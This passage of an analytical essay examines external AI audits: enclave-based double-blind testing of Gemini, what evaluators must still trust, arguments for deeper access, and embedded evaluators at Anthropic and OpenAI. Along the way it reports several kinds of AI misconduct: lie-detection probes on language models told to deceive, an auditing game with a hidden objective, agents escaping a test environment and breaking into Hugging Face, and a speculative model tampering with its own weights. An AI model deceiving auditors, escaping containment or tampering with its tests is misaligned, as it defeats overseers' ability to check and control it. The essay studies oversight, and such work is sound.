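- Outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. They can compare its fingerprint with a published value, but cannot recreate the value themselves.
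- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Any one of these three compromises would be reasonable in a pilot, but together they matter more, because each made AVERI rely on the company it was testing. Google owned the model and the cloud, supplied code that AVERI could not fully inspect, and ran the service that verified the machine. Isaac and colleagues nevertheless write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper supports a weaker claim, that Google would have had to make a deliberate effort to see them. That protection is still useful, since much of the worry about leaked questions concerns accidents, such as a log that ends up in a training set. It is less useful to an evaluator who suspects the company of cheating.

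The 2024 pilot was stronger in this one respect, because its cloud belonged to Microsoft, which was neither the evaluator nor the model's owner, and Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the attestation checks. But the pilot's secrets were fake, and real secrets have so far been hosted only by an interested party. The design allows an evaluator to ask for both a neutral host and real secrets, although Google might be reluctant to put its weights in a competitor's data centre.

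The people who judged the pilot a success also had an interest in it. Trask's employer, Google, owned the model, and his nonprofit, OpenMined, supplied the software. The paper lists him under both, and lists half of its thirty authors under Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks Google for early funding. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts credits for using their models, including Google DeepMind's. None of this makes the paper's account wrong, and the paper openly lists the weak points. But no outside team has yet published an attempt to break the arrangement.

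### What the evaluator still has to trust

Even a run that followed the design exactly would require some trust. The chip's manufacturer has to keep its certification keys safe, and the secrets inside each chip must not leak. The processor's microcode and security firmware, the lowest layers of software, are closed-source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since the same manufacturer already vouches for the chip. They add that this layer is the same for every customer, which stops a cloud provider from giving one of them an altered version.

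Their main argument is that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to read the data, and have little reason to. But the cloud provider may not need the manufacturer's help. It has physical access to its own machines, and Schneier reports that researchers with such access have defeated the latest enclave protections from all three chipmakers. This is another reason to prefer a host with no stake in the result.

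Ordinary mistakes are probably a more common danger than conspiracy. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports finding 28 problems in an enclave system that WhatsApp built to run AI on private messages. Eight were serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy guarantees, even though WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has plenty of engineers. One lesson was that attestation covers only what the enclave has measured, so an unsafe system can still produce a valid report. A small evaluator needs someone with Trail of Bits' skills to judge how far to trust such a report.

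### Is it the model the public uses?

Even if the enclave works perfectly and the evaluator gets an honest score, she can't tell from attestation whether the weights Google loaded are the ones used in the public service. She knows only which software ran. The public service runs on other machines, perhaps with extra instructions and filters around the model. A company could submit a more cautious version for the test, or change the model afterwards, which is the edit problem again.

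She could run a crude check herself by sending harmless prompts to the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers. This would catch a completely different model, but would be much less likely to catch one that differed only on dangerous requests. She can't use her secret questions for this check, because sending them to the public service would reveal them.

In 2023, Bluemke and colleagues proposed a trusted public registry of models, audits and findings as a fuller answer. Users of a deployed model would receive cryptographic evidence that its outputs came from the version in the registry. The developer of an education app, for instance, could check that the app's model had passed an audit for use with children. Interest groups could submit their own tests, and the registry would record which model versions passed them.

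To make this work with enclaves, the company would also have to run its public service in them, and have them attest to the fingerprints of both the weights and the software. That is a much larger commitment than lending one processor for a pilot. Companies also adjust their models often, and even a trivial adjustment changes the fingerprint, so the last audit would no longer cover the model after an update. Bluemke and colleagues anticipated this and wanted audits quick enough to repeat after every small change. Such audits are some way off, since five questions to GPT-2 took 28 minutes of negotiation, and legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026.

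## Calls for deeper access, and how Trask's claims have changed

AVERI judged Gemini by its answers to prompts. Many researchers think an auditor needs much more, however well an enclave protects her questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of this case. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. White-box access also lets her examine the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results.

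They object to black-box testing mainly because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. The auditor has to guess which ones matter, and may miss a fault that only a strange input triggers. She also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. With white-box access, she can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of finding them by trial and error. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it still has a hidden dangerous ability.

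Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, view black-box access more favorably. They call it the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The two papers are compatible, since Cen and Alur do not settle when an auditor would need more access.

A 2025 experiment gives some support to the case for deeper access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show which of them mattered. If the training data made the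 difference, a company could let an auditor's code search that data without releasing the weights.

By January 2026, the argument had widened from the model to the whole company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. They warn against concluding that a company is safe because one of its systems passed a test. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend Level 1, which matches the best current practice, for all leading developers. Level 2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

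Attestation might help with that last goal, since it lets an auditor check some of a company's claims for herself, but she can't use an enclave to interview employees. Brundage and three of his co-authors also co-wrote Trask's paper on the Gemini test, which suggests they see the two approaches as complementary.

### How much does access help?

Goyal and colleagues treated access, data and computing power as three resources an auditor might want more of. They measured data by the number of the model's responses the auditor could examine, and computing power by the size of the "probe", a small neural network that carried out the audit. They tested many combinations of these resources on three tasks, running each combination 64 times.

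The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to audit. Larger probes cut the error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs.

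In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess, however many she collected. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, seeing the number behind each prediction added 0.08. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the one nearest the input added a further 0.05. Access mattered most in this task, but the average still reached only about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access would often be fooled.

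With an enclave, an auditor doesn't need to look for signs of a swap in the model's internals if she can check that the software really passes her question to the model. In the Gemini test, however, AVERI couldn't inspect all of that software.

The third task, lie detection, used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained on conversations in which the model was instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. With only the text of the replies, they scored between 0.78 (on Mistral) and 0.91 (on Gemma). Adding the internal layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

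Goyal and colleagues conclude that access matters more than data or computing power for detecting lies. That is true on average, but access to one layer gave almost all of the benefit, and on Mistral more data could make up for missing layers. Even with full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. On one of these, in which the model changes its answer because the user seems to intend harm, the probe for Llama scored 0.49. More access made results on these lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples.

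These results are evidence against a general rule that auditors should get as much access as possible. They are weaker evidence on whether an auditor needs the weights or the training data, because Goyal and colleagues didn't test either. The first two tasks also used tiny classifiers with five inputs each.

### Touching, seeing and approving

People who argue about "access" often confuse three things: what the audit code may touch, what the auditor may see, and who approves the code. Casper and colleagues separate the first two with what they call "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model but not copy its weights. They say this allows every white-box technique they list except copying the weights.

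An auditor could therefore examine a model's internals by submitting code, without holding the weights. For example, she could submit a lie detector that reads one internal layer and get back a single score per reply. Trask and the advocates of deeper access therefore disagree less than they appear to, at least for tests that an auditor can specify in advance.

Open-ended research is harder because someone studying a model's internals looks at one result, forms a guess and tries something else, perhaps hundreds of times. If each round took 28 minutes, as the 2024 enclave pilot did, two hundred rounds would take about 93 hours, or nearly twelve eight-hour days, with staff from both organisations on the call. Later approvals might go faster.

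An owner could save time by approving a whole class of operations at once. But the auditor would then see many more results, and enough records of a model's internal activity might help someone reconstruct the model. Goyal and colleagues say their method could study the freedom to choose each query based on earlier answers, but they didn't vary it. So their experiments don't measure the effect of restricting that freedom, which is the drawback that matters most for Trask's proposal.

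A model owner who reads an auditor's code before approving it also learns what the auditor is testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat this as half of a "mutual privacy problem". The problem is mutual when the auditor needs to know some of what the owner wants to keep private, and the owner needs to know some of what the auditor wants to keep private. For instance, the owner may need assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to watch her work, which reveals her questions.

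Their example of what can go wrong is Volkswagen, whose cars detected an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and then changed how their emission controls worked. An AI company would not need to detect a test this way, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Bucknall and colleagues support the premise of double-blind evaluation, but they criticize Trask's 2023 procedure because it shows the owner all the audit code, and the 2024 pilot because it showed the evaluator the model's architecture. The 2026 design is meant to fix both problems. Bucknall and colleagues thank Trask for comments on their paper, so their support is not wholly independent.

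They also consider the opposite view, that an owner who knows what the evaluator is doing can help her do it better. After an audit by the organisation now called METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's staff said they thought they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach.

### Trusted people on the inside

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give outside evaluators deeper access by inviting a few of them in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Like Trask, Anthropic starts from the problem that some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, but its answer is to let trusted people see the information and report their conclusions. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent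 chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can, however, require them to redact some sensitive findings.

The November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what this kind of access is useful for. METR wanted to know how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. An approved computation seems unlikely to have answered that, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and even Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement about the redacted evidence.

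OpenAI's version is more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one agreement. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

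Transluce itself points out that this access is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had said it would do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI had broken its promise but welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced the company to run it.

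The best argument for embedding people is that some problems never show up in a test of the finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the trouble arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually test. Apollo was then preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in the conclusion, but the point is sound. A double-blind test of the released model would also have missed the problem.

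METR's investigation of the break-in also shows that being on a company's premises does not guarantee deep access. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. This is close to Trask's arrangement in that the company approved the questions, but it gave neither side the technical protection his would provide.

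Embedded evaluators can go deeper than an enclave test because they can read documents, talk to staff and follow up on surprises. They are less independent, since they work on the company's premises and may need it to approve their staff and access, but the enclave in the Gemini test also belonged to the company being tested. An embedded evaluator who uses the company's computers also has to trust the company not to look at her questions.

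The difference in scale may matter most in the long run. A company can host six people, but not every university that wants to study its models. Many more researchers could study the models by submitting code, and others could repeat their tests. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has stressed repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But the advantage in scale is still theoretical, because Trask's pilots have involved only a few hand-picked organisations.

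### What Trask now claims

Trask's own claims have also changed. In 2023, OpenMined told the Senate that outsiders could get answers to nearly any statistical question and learn nothing else. A year later, Trask and colleagues wrote in their report on the enclave pilot that the "practical feasibility" of secure computation between evaluators and developers "remains unproven". This refined the earlier claim more than it withdrew it, because the Senate statement had already said that its main example worked "in theory". The 2024 post accepts that the technology can keep the secrets, but questions whether organisations with different ideas of what is confidential can agree on a computation at all.

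In the 2026 paper, Trask and colleagues write that an enclave comes close to being a "trustless system" but is not one. This is another refinement, and it is useful because it clarifies whom evaluators have to trust.

Trask and colleagues come closer to a retreat in the same paper when they say that many evaluators "require (and receive)" direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, such as reading a model's internal activity and altering it to see what changes. In 2023, OpenMined had declared that privacy, security and intellectual property were no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. Now Trask and colleagues concede that the evaluators who get the weights tend to be those with deep relationships with the model's owner, such as its own employees. But they are describing current practice, and approved code in an enclave could in principle run both of those tests, though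 neither enclave pilot tried to.

The purpose of Trask's audits has changed more. In 2023, OpenMined wanted audits to measure effects on users, whereas the 2026 paper is about keeping test prompts secret. That problem is new and real, but by OpenMined's earlier standard, prompting a model is only the equivalent of the test-tube stage. Trask has not renounced the earlier goal, but in practice this is a retreat from it. The study linking a platform's records to its users' health remains hypothetical.

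The 2026 paper also suggests a new use for enclaves, which it labels as speculation. If an advanced model tried to tamper with its own weights or testing environment, the paper says, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. That would be valuable after the Hugging Face break-in. But the enclave takes its fingerprints as the software loads, so it would need another way to catch a model that made changes later.

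Trask has meanwhile taken on the broader problem of who controls the sources behind AI outputs. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* describes a system in which data owners decide how much to contribute to each AI output, and users decide which sources to rely on. A hospital might let its data support answers about cancer but nothing else. A medical student could ask for an answer based only on peer-reviewed journals. OpenMined says today's models can't offer this because training blends the sources together without recording what each one contributed.

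OpenMined now says that privacy-enhancing technologies are not enough for this. They can hide the hospital's records during training, but they don't let the hospital choose which of the finished model's answers its data will support. This is the copy problem with a trained model instead of a forwarded photograph. Trask's case for audits never depended on solving it, so OpenMined is raising a new problem more than retreating from his earlier claims.

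OpenMined also lists AI evaluations among the problems that attribution-based control would help solve, but the case for that is weak. A list of sources might help an auditor trace a bad answer back to bad data, but she could not use it to find out how often a model gives dangerous answers or what happens to the people who act on them.
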